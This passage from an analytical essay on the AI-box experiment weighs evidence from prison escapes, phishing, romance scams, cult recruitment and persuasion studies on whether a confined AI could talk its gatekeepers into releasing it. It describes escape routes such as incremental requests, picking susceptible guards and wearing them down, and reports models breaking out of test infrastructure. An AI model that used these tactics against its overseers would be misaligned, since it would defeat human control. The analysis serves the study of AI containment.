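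The author also concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushes, the harder the other pushes back. The same commenter replied that peer pressure works the opposite way, because each person who joins in encourages others to join. Whichever is right, the author heard from people on both sides, whereas nobody in an AI-box trial helps the gatekeeper argue for refusal. A facility could assign a colleague to do that.

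### Prisoners, guards and parole boards

Prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison, as Arenamontanus's colleague had objected. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* imagines Yudkowsky in prison and expresses strong doubt that he could get a guard to release him within a few hours. *Levels of superpersuasion* concludes that confining a human-level intelligence is not too hard when people really try. Prison staff have sometimes helped prisoners escape, but the objection requires only that this be rare.

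A commenter on the *Lord of the Rings* essay replied that most prisoners have little to offer a guard or threaten them with. The authorities would almost certainly identify a guard who let someone go, and the prisoner would have to spend the rest of their life in hiding. An AI might have far more to offer and no need to hide. Another commenter pointed out that a guard who released an AI could also face arrest. The comparison with prisoners is therefore more relevant to the guard's motives than to the AI's powers.

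Byzantine Laser expanded on Arenamontanus's reply that a prison is a system and not one person. A guard who wants to help a prisoner escape must also get the prisoner past a colleague at the front door, who probably cares much less about freeing them. The guard knows this, so is less likely to try. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of an AI's links to the outside world to people who have little or no contact with it. Arenamontanus added that the AI's answers could go to someone other than the person asking the questions.

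But a parole board may be a better comparison than a prison guard. Yudkowsky's rules give the gatekeeper the right to release the AI as well as the physical ability. A parole board has that right over prisoners, which a guard lacks, and part of its job is to judge whether a prisoner has become safe. King Shere, another contributor to Byzantine Laser's thread, thought that unreformed criminals can win such people over. Decivre replied that no appeal will help a prisoner serving life without parole, and expected people to treat a potentially dangerous AI the same way. The example of prisons is therefore encouraging for anyone who means to confine an AI permanently, but less so for builders who want to question an AI and release it if they like the answers.

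### Repeated attempts and several approvals

*Levels of superpersuasion* acknowledges the counterargument that "the AI only has to succeed once". Hippke and Learned's argument about repeated risks applies to a guard's conversations too. Suppose the AI has a 0.1% chance of persuading the guard in any one conversation, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of at least one release in 1,000 conversations is

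1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. At one conversation a day, this would take less than three years. To keep the total risk below 1%, the chance per conversation would have to be no more than about one in 100,000. Trials could not confirm that a guard was this reliable, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 conversations without a release.

But the conversations may not be independent. Suppose the AI can persuade one guard in 1,000 and the others will never give in. The chance of a release is only 0.1% if the same guard holds all 1,000 conversations, but it is 63% again if a different guard holds each one. Rotating the guards makes it harder for the AI to learn about each of them, but gives it more chances to meet someone it can persuade. A facility could do better by testing a small group thoroughly and using only those who hold out.

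Requiring several people to agree, as Arepo proposed, reduces the risk of each attempt. If three gatekeepers must all approve a release and each independently has a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three do is

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

or about 22%, little more than a third of the risk with a single gatekeeper. But one argument that works on everybody would undo most of this. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of finding such an argument, and otherwise each gatekeeper independently has a 20% chance of agreeing. Each still agrees 60% of the time overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), but the chance that all three agree is now

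0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.50

so three-quarters of the reduction has disappeared. Gatekeepers who share a profession, an employer and a way of thinking are more likely to find the same argument convincing.

The voting rule matters too. Yudkowsky's list of untested variants includes a committee that decides by majority. If three independent gatekeepers each have a 60% chance of being persuaded, a majority would approve the release about 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single gatekeeper. In another variant, the gatekeepers are supposed to free the AI only if all agree, but each is physically able to do it alone, and the AI can talk to each in secret. If each of the three independently has a 60% chance of being persuaded to break the rule, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. At 60% each, adding gatekeepers makes the box safer only if none of them can open it without the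 others.

### Release without a persuaded gatekeeper

All these calculations assume that the AI stays confined until somebody talks to it and decides to let it out. In practice, developers have given their systems internet access for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that used a web browser to answer questions more accurately. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the AI assistant OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, so it can manage their inbox and calendar, run programs and browse the internet. Better-known assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do these things too.

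The If Anyone Builds It website says that, about fifteen years ago, sceptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. It says they were wrong because an AI that can read email and use the web makes more money, and a company that tightly confined its own system would lose out to a more reckless competitor. Companies gave AI this freedom without an AI having to persuade them.

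The premises concern what would happen if people tried to confine a superhuman AI. Companies are not trying, but that doesn't show they would succeed, so the premises could still be true. The conclusion is less important, though, because an AI doesn't need to argue for access that its developer has already given it.

A confined model may also escape without persuading anyone. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the test infrastructure, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI-box rules exclude technical escapes, so even if every gatekeeper had refused to release the AI, the experiment would not have ruled out this kind of escape.

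Persuasion could still matter when developers screen a model before releasing it. A commenter on datawitch's account of losing to Ra noted that this screening partly depends on people reading what the model writes and deciding whether it is safe. The commenter thought these employees were overconfident about their ability to avoid being fooled. They have some of a gatekeeper's authority, but unlike prison guards, they work for an institution that usually wants to let out what they are guarding, because a company wants to release its product. The company is supposed to help them resist the AI's persuasion, but it may be pushing them in the same direction.

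## Fraud, cult recruitment and prison staff as evidence about gatekeepers

Nobody has yet had to guard a superhuman AI, but people often talk others into acting against their duty or their own interest. Prison staff have helped inmates escape, employees have let attackers into their company's computers, and lonely people have sent their savings to someone they had never met. In the 1970s, young people left home to join new religions after a few weeks of workshops. Many of these people had far more to lose than an AI-box gatekeeper. In some cases researchers counted the people who refused, which nobody has done for the box trials.

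### The escape from Clinton Correctional Facility

In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York, through holes they had cut in the back walls of their cells. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran the prison tailor shop where both men worked, had supplied them with tools.

CNN's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell's confession* (2015) summarises how she came to help Matt and Sweat escape. Matt talked to her every day and made her feel special. Within a month he asked her to phone his daughter to check whether a painting had arrived, and she did, although she knew it was wrong. Later she asked him to paint her children as a present for her husband, and bought him boxing gloves in return. She also got him two pairs of lighted glasses, supposedly so that he and Sweat could paint at night. She realised that the men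 were cutting their way out only after Matt kept coming to work tired, and she continued to supply them. The final plan was for her to drug her husband and pick the men up, and for Matt then to kill her husband. She had a panic attack and never went to meet them.

Mitchell has given two explanations for helping. In her confession she said she enjoyed the attention and "the thought of a different life". In a later interview, which Time reported, she said she had brought only cookies and brownies at first, refused to get tools, and gave in when Matt threatened to hurt her husband. She also accused Matt of sexual violence in the confession. An AI with only a text channel could flatter a guard for months but could not assault one, so the case is weaker evidence about persuasion if she acted mainly out of fear. As with the gatekeepers, her account of what she did is more reliable than her account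 of why she did it.

A guard, Gene Palmer, gave in for more ordinary reasons. The Meridian Star's *Guard says he did favors for inmates in exchange for paintings, info* quotes his statement that he handed Matt a package of hamburger meat through the cell door. Mitchell had hidden tools in the meat. Palmer had also given the men pliers and a screwdriver. According to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*, Palmer received six months in jail, and Mitchell received a prison sentence of two years and four months to seven years.

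Neither Mitchell nor Palmer ever opened a gate, so they would both have won as gatekeepers under Yudkowsky's rule that smaller concessions do not count as a release. The rule keeps a trial's result clear, but it does not count the small favours these prisoners used to escape, which came from people who might have refused to let them out.

New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, interviewed more than 170 witnesses and put most of the blame on the institution. Courthouse News (2016) reports her finding that Sweat worked in the tunnels on about 85 nights, during which officers should have made more than 400 bed checks. If each check had independently had only a 1% chance of catching him, he would have got through 400 of them less than 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). He got through because officers skipped the checks or barely looked. WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In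 Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) adds that nobody searched Mitchell's bags, although the rules required routine searches. By February 2015 officials were investigating her relationship with Sweat, but they failed to interview relevant witnesses.

Arenamontanus thought it was harder to talk one's way out of a prison than out of a box with a lone gatekeeper, because a prison is a system. The system at Clinton prison had many safeguards on paper, but the same complacency had weakened most of them.

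### How often prison staff give in

Escapes of this kind are rare. State officials said that nobody had broken out of Clinton in about 150 years. The criminologist Jeff Mellow called it "super rare" for staff to help someone escape (Crime and Justice Research Alliance, 2022). He and his colleagues studied 503 escapes from 398 American facilities in 2009, and Good Morning America's *Jailers face mounting questions after string of suspected murderers escape* reports that the vast majority of escapes are "walkaways". His co-author Bryce Peterson told KRDO that escapees get help from friends or family much more often than from staff. The United States Sentencing Commission found that nobody sentenced for a federal escape offence in fiscal year 2023 received the longer sentence for officers and prison employees who help someone escape.

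Staff who form forbidden relationships with prisoners are more common. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists 42 officers investigated over such allegations in 2024/25. That is about one in 500 of the just over 20,000 officers of the relevant grades in England and Wales. Another answer from the ministry counts 15 officers convicted over such relationships in 2025. The Independent gives a higher figure of 144 staff investigated in 2024, of whom 30 faced sanctions. Investigators miss some relationships and some allegations are false, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

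If every officer ran this one-in-500 risk every year, about 4% would face such an investigation in a twenty-year career (1 − 0.998²⁰). Most of these relationships have nothing to do with escape, but they give a prisoner the kind of hold on an officer that Matt had on Mitchell.

Prisoners also choose which staff to target. A researcher who interviewed prisoners about these relationships writes in The Conversation that some men look for staff with unhappy marriages or a recent divorce, then learn their habits over months or years. One prisoner, Felix, who said "time is on my side", began by offering small gifts of food, which some staff accepted and others refused.

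New York tightened security after the escape, but CNN's *3 years after an illicit relationship led to a riveting escape* (2018) reports that the inspector general later found another forbidden relationship at Clinton, involving a false identity and a prepaid phone. Bag searches, which can keep out tools, cannot stop staff from becoming fond of a prisoner they see every day.

### Phishing tests at a hospital system

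Organisations measure how well their staff resist phishing (emails that try to trick the reader into clicking a dangerous link) by sending them fake phishing emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed one of the largest such tests, at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received about one fake email a month and failed if they clicked the link.

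The wording of the email made a large difference. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a notice about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees fell for an email, but after eight months 56% had done so at least once. About a quarter had done so at least twice, and one person fell for them every time.

Across all the emails, the average failure rate was about 13%. If every employee had been equally likely to fail, about 64% would have failed at least once. The actual figure was only slightly lower, at 56%, so failures were somewhat concentrated but spread well beyond a gullible minority. Passing the first test was therefore only weak evidence that an employee would pass the next.

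Training hardly helped. The hospital randomly assigned employees either to one of four kinds of instruction, shown when they clicked a bad link, or to a control group that saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Over half of the training sessions that followed a click ended within ten seconds. People who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier study by Daniele Lain's team, which Ho and colleagues cite, followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not help and may have made things slightly worse.

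Neither study tested people who were determined to refuse. The employees were busy, the click took a second, and they did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them, whereas a gatekeeper knows exactly what the AI wants. The hospital's figures are therefore a reason to worry about inattention and about any plan that relies on a training course to harden guards, but they provide little evidence about whether an attentive guard would agree to a release.

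Phishing may still be a good model for concessions that do not look like letting the AI out. An employee at an AI company who approves a routine request from a confined system, one of hundreds that week, is more like a nurse opening a phishing email about vacation than like Tarwedge debating whether the AI deserves its freedom.

### Romance scams and long contact

Romance scams involve slower persuasion. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, these fraudsters build a relationship, wait until the conversation turns to money, and then offer to help with an investment. Reported losses rose 22% in 2025 to $1.48 billion. The FTC notice prints "million", which must be a mistake, because NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) uses the agency's data to report losses of $1.162 billion for the first nine months alone.

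In those nine months people filed 55,604 reports, 33,914 of which involved a financial loss. The median loss was about $2,050 but the average was about $34,000, so a minority of victims lost far more than the rest. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its internet crime centre, lists 23,159 complaints about romance and confidence fraud, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. It counts cryptocurrency investment scams separately, although many of them also begin on a dating app or with a friendly message. Those scams cost Americans $7.2 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to the FBI, the scammers often build trust for several weeks or months before they suggest investing.

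The fraud figures are useful evidence that text alone can persuade people to act against their own interest, because people who lose their savings this way have plainly done so, often without any other form of contact.

Reports of romance scams are hard to turn into a success rate. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress, cites an estimate that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If the same share applied to romance scams, the 33,914 people who reported a loss would represent about 700,000 victims, fewer than 0.3% of American adults. But we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many people the fraudsters wrote to, and nobody knows that.

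Quartz (2026) notes that about four in five of the people who complained about imposter scams in 2025 had lost nothing. These complaints cannot show what share of all targets pay, because most people who delete a suspicious message never report it, and many victims do not know they have anything to report. NBC Miami reports that when the FBI contacted about 4,323 victims of cryptocurrency scams, 76% did not know they were being cheated.

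That last figure shows a large difference from the AI box. Most of these victims thought they were investing their money with a friend's help, not giving it to a criminal. A gatekeeper knows from the start that the AI wants to get out and may be lying. The closest a boxed AI could come to a romance scam would be to persuade its guard over several months that it was safe, so that releasing it no longer felt like a betrayal.

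### Searching for a target and being given one

A fraudster does not have to be very persuasive, because he can write to a million people and spend his time on the few who answer. An AI in a box has to persuade the guard it has been given. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained in 2012 that some fraudsters even make their first message implausible to avoid wasting effort on sceptics, who are driven away by a ridiculous story about a Nigerian fortune.

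An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would eventually pay, and that a fraudster writes to a million people. His first message gets an answer from half of those who would pay and from one in 200 of the rest. He then has 500 good prospects and 4,995 bad ones. If he talks to all of them at length, he will succeed in about 9% of his conversations:

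500 ÷ (500 + 4,995) ≈ 0.09

He has persuaded one in 2,000 of the people he wrote to, and his chance with a person someone else had picked at random would be one in 1,000. Someone who saw only these conversations would think he could persuade one person in eleven, because they would miss the filter, which accounts for most of his success.

The box trials filter people differently than email scams do. Yudkowsky wanted opponents who could not imagine giving in, and Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper paid to test their resolve. These gatekeepers volunteered because they expected to refuse, so a release by one of them is more impressive than a payment by someone who replied to a "Nigerian prince" email. Corwin's trials may be the exception, since he approached his gatekeepers himself.

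An AI that cannot choose its guard can still try different appeals. The hospital's first email fooled about one employee in ten, but a varied series of eight fooled more than half of the same employees at least once. A guard who faces a different appeal every week could be worn down in a similar way. However, the hospital's emails came about a month apart, and employees who did not click received no training afterwards. A guard hears every appeal from the same AI, and after seeing through one manipulative appeal will probably be more suspicious of the next.

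The distinction also disappears if hundreds of employees each have some power over the AI, because it can then look for one it can persuade. Felix and the other prisoners in the interviews had only the staff of one prison to choose from, and they often found someone they could persuade.

### Who joined the Unification Church

Of the three cases, cult recruitment has the best count of people who said no. In the 1970s, many parents and journalists believed that the Unification Church, whose members the public called Moonies, could brainwash almost anyone who came to its residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this belief by following what happened to attendees, and published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

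Barker's main figures cover just over 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. The programme began with a weekend, and interested guests could continue to a one-week workshop and then a three-week one. About 90% of those who attended the first weekend did not join. Most who joined left within about two years, so fewer than one guest in twenty stayed. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar joining rate in the United States, about 9% of 104 workshop guests.

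An irresistible technique should have worked on more than a tenth of the people who attended the workshops. Barker also compared recruits with guests who did not join and with similar people who had no contact with the movement. She found little sign that recruits were unusually weak or suggestible. People who seemed especially vulnerable often did not join, or soon left.

But 10% is a high rate for a decision that could mean giving up a job or a degree and living in a community that raised money on the street. The rate is high partly because the guests had chosen to visit. Recruiters approached many more people than agreed to come, so a far smaller share of those approached joined. Unlike a gatekeeper, the guests had not resolved to refuse, and some were looking for a religious commitment. They were also surrounded by friendly believers, while a gatekeeper talks to one party through a screen.

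The 10% who joined are more relevant to a guard than the smaller number who stayed, because a guard who regrets a release may be unable to reverse it, whereas a recruit who regrets joining can go home. The workshops also give some support for a compulsory delay, since most guests went home after the first weekend and did not join.

### Mercier's argument that people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such failures are normal. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues against the old idea that people are gullible. He reasons that if communication had regularly harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, and it could not have evolved. People therefore have what he calls open vigilance. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, examine the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has honest intentions. When these checks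 give no clear answer, people tend to reject a message that would change their minds.

A good deal of evidence suggests that people are hard to persuade. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. During the Korean War, Chinese captors spent months trying to convert American prisoners. When the war ended, more than 4,000 went home and only 21 refused.

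Mercier accepts that many people hold strange beliefs but thinks they seldom act on them when doing so would have serious consequences for them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding abused children. Most of those who said they believed it did nothing, or left the restaurant a bad review. One man came with a rifle to free the children. On Mercier's account, this man was unusual because he treated the belief as people treat beliefs that matter to them.

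For the AI box, this means that a guard who thinks a release could kill people should be very hard to persuade, and that gatekeepers in the trials gave in partly because a release would not hurt anyone. It also fits Mitchell's behaviour on the night of the escape. She had broken the rules for months, but she stayed away when the plan was about to get her husband killed.

By then, however, the prisoners had escaped. Vigilance protects people against proposals they recognise as dangerous, and none of Matt's early requests looked dangerous. An AI that asks for a little more each time could gain a lot of access before its guard felt that anything important was at stake.

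Romance scams raise a different difficulty for Mercier, although he can correctly reply that the victims are a tiny share of the people fraudsters contact. The victims had every reason to care about their savings, and some were probably careful at first. But people treat months of friendly contact as evidence of good intentions, and it is no evidence of them when someone is paid to be friendly. Vigilance may likewise lead a guard to trust an AI more the longer they talk and the AI behaves well.

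The best reply is that vigilance evolved among people of roughly equal intelligence, so a listener could usually find the flaw in a dishonest argument or check it with a friend. Mercier's own research emphasises that people change their minds when they hear good reasons, especially in conversation. That openness is useful as long as good reasons usually support true conclusions. A superhuman AI might argue for a false conclusion in ways that no human could fault. The record of elections and prison camps doesn't test this, because all the persuaders were human. A guard could refuse every argument too complicated to check, which is sensible but gives up some of the benefit of asking the AI anything.

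Finally, Mercier's evidence is mostly about averages, such as how few votes a campaign changes. A boxed AI could fail to persuade 99 guards and still escape by persuading one.

### Which record comes closest

The table compares the gatekeeper's position with the others.

| | Knows what the persuader wants | Has a duty to refuse | Usual contact | How persuader and target meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
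| AI-box gatekeeper | Yes | Yes, within the game | Hours | Usually volunteers |
| Prison staff | Yes, in general | Yes | Months or years | Prisoners choose among the staff they meet |
| Employees who receive phishing emails | No | Yes | Seconds | Attackers can write to everyone |
| Romance scam victims | Usually not | No | Weeks or months | Fraudsters search widely |
| Workshop guests | In part | No | Days or weeks | Recruiters invite many, and few come |

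Of the three groups, prison staff most closely match an AI's gatekeeper. They know their prisoners want to get out, and they have promised not to help. They are trained and face punishment for breaking the rules. They also deal with the same prisoners every day, as a real guard would with an AI. Their record suggests that human persuaders seldom get staff to help with an escape, but can sometimes do so even at a maximum-security prison.

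This evidence also casts some doubt on the box trials. The trials of known length that ended in release took between two and a half and about four hours. Matt and Mitchell talked every day, and Matt's first recorded request was only for a phone call to his daughter. Professional fraudsters usually spend weeks on a target before they mention money. Either the AI players overcame real resolve much faster than professional criminals do, or their gatekeepers had less resolve to overcome. The second explanation is more plausible, because there was no real prisoner to release.

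## Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades

Records of fraud and prison escapes have no comparison group, so they can't show what people would have done if nobody had tried to persuade them. Experiments can, because they randomly assign some people to a persuader and others to a neutral conversation. Researchers have now run many experiments in which the persuader is a real AI instead of a human playing one, but none measures whether people would let an AI out of confinement.

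### AI against expert human persuaders

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

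The human persuaders ranged from crowd workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours' pay for preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
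| Best crowd workers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by 13 or 14 points. In the first two experiments, which included everyone in the table except the canvassers, no individual human did as well as the AI average. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

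The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

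A facility controls the channel to its boxed AI, so it could impose a similar speed limit. The guard would still face something as persuasive as a champion debater. The limit would also do little against an appeal that doesn't depend on making many claims, and the people who won release while playing the AI had all typed at human speed.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading resembles SoundLogic's change of mind about releasing Tuxedage.

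### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (*g* = 0.02, *p* = .530). Here *g* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, so 0.02 is negligible.

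This finding is compatible with the AI's lead over expert debaters, because the earlier studies tested AI under different conditions. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of those included used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than the models the debaters faced. In seven of the twelve comparisons, people read a single message and could not reply. The results also varied widely between studies. Differences in model, format and topic together accounted for about 82% of that variation, although none was statistically significant alone.

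Twelve comparisons are too few to separate these causes, especially since they overlap. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used a single message, and every comparison with a Claude model used a conversation. The human persuaders' skill also matters, since the AI's lead over debaters was little more than half its lead over crowd workers. But a lack of skill does not explain why the AI beat the debaters, who were the stronger opponents.

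The format used for human persuaders can also distort a comparison with AI. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched a human advocate on video for 30 to 60 seconds, while others could chat with a model for more than eight minutes. If the model does better in such a comparison, the extra time may be part of the reason.

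More recent evidence also suggests that AI models differ too much in persuasiveness to be treated as one category. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a much smaller model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations.

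### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the causes. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and again measured changes in agreement against a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports the explanation that format matters.

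Training a model with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model to shape its behaviour, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also made a small model that anyone can download more persuasive by having it write at least twelve possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of one version of GPT-4o.

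Personal information helped much less, adding about 0.4 points on average. The models had only a person's stated opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party. The AI-box players who thought that knowing the gatekeeper was important could still be right, because a player can know far more than this, as Ra did from living with datawitch. The result suggests that basic facts about a guard would not help a boxed AI much, but it does not show what years of friendship or private messages would add.

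Telling models to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. It also made some models less accurate. When GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Instructing a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims this combination made were inaccurate. This is a reason for a guard to have someone else check the AI's claims before anyone acts on them.

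### When listeners are paid to be right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, one of the studies in the meta-analysis, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers. This gave the quiz takers a reason to resist persuasion, whereas people in opinion studies lose nothing by being persuaded. The researchers also paid human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

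The first experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the rates were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because people choose some wrong answers without any persuasion. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered this to 62.4%, and Claude lowered it to 55.1%, a drop about twice as large.

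Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. After quiz takers apparently saw through one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human persuader made almost no difference. But quiz takers who were suspicious of Claude still followed its advice about as often as others followed a human's.

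A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders, although DeepSeek was better at steering people towards wrong answers. The quiz takers had money to lose by giving in, which made them more like gatekeepers than people who only report an opinion are. But they often did not know the right answer and had good reason to consider advice, whereas a gatekeeper knows from the start which answer wins.

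### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations. After a conversation, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

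Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested single messages instead of conversations. In two experiments, 658 and 642 participants read posts for six charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than posts by behavioural science graduates or paid amateurs.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst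 of eight ways to get signatures.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not support a cause, but it got signatures mostly from people who already did. A gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse seems more like an opponent than a supporter who has not yet signed. But some gatekeepers may have been partly sympathetic. For example, pinkgothic's moral appeal may have moved Tarwedge to act on a value he already held.

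In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side. People who talked to the model about policy were more willing to sign a petition, but the researchers detected no effect on donations. In the investment task, the model made people more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the supplement task, it changed some beliefs but had no detectable effect on actions.

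The model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies on policy when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. The two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, so counting manipulative phrases would be a poor way for a facility to judge how dangerous its AI was. The team says it kept the stakes low because deliberately causing participants real harm would be unethical. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and participants could give up only small bonuses.

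### Persuasion outside a survey

Ordinary users can avoid a subject that a paid participant has to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group about ten times as far, by 0.36 standard deviations.

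Four in ten people in the first group never encountered an argument about basic income, and the others usually saw only a brief remark. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into long political arguments. This criticism matters less for the AI box, where the gatekeeper must keep talking and a real guard would be paid to listen. The experiment is evidence against the idea that an AI could easily win people over with occasional hints, but it did not test a close relationship like the one Matt built with Joyce Mitchell.

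In a more controversial experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The Decoder reports that they posted 1,783 comments over four months. A comment succeeded if the person who had started the discussion credited it with changing their view. According to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025), the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. The best version, which used personal details inferred from each person's earlier posts, succeeded 18% of the time.

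The researchers randomly chose which of three AI versions answered each post, but they did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, so the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between AI versions. The AI may also have succeeded partly by lying about who was speaking. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

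The forum's moderators complained that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said that telling users would have made an important study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but said the risks were minimal and did not justify suppressing the results. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The team then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

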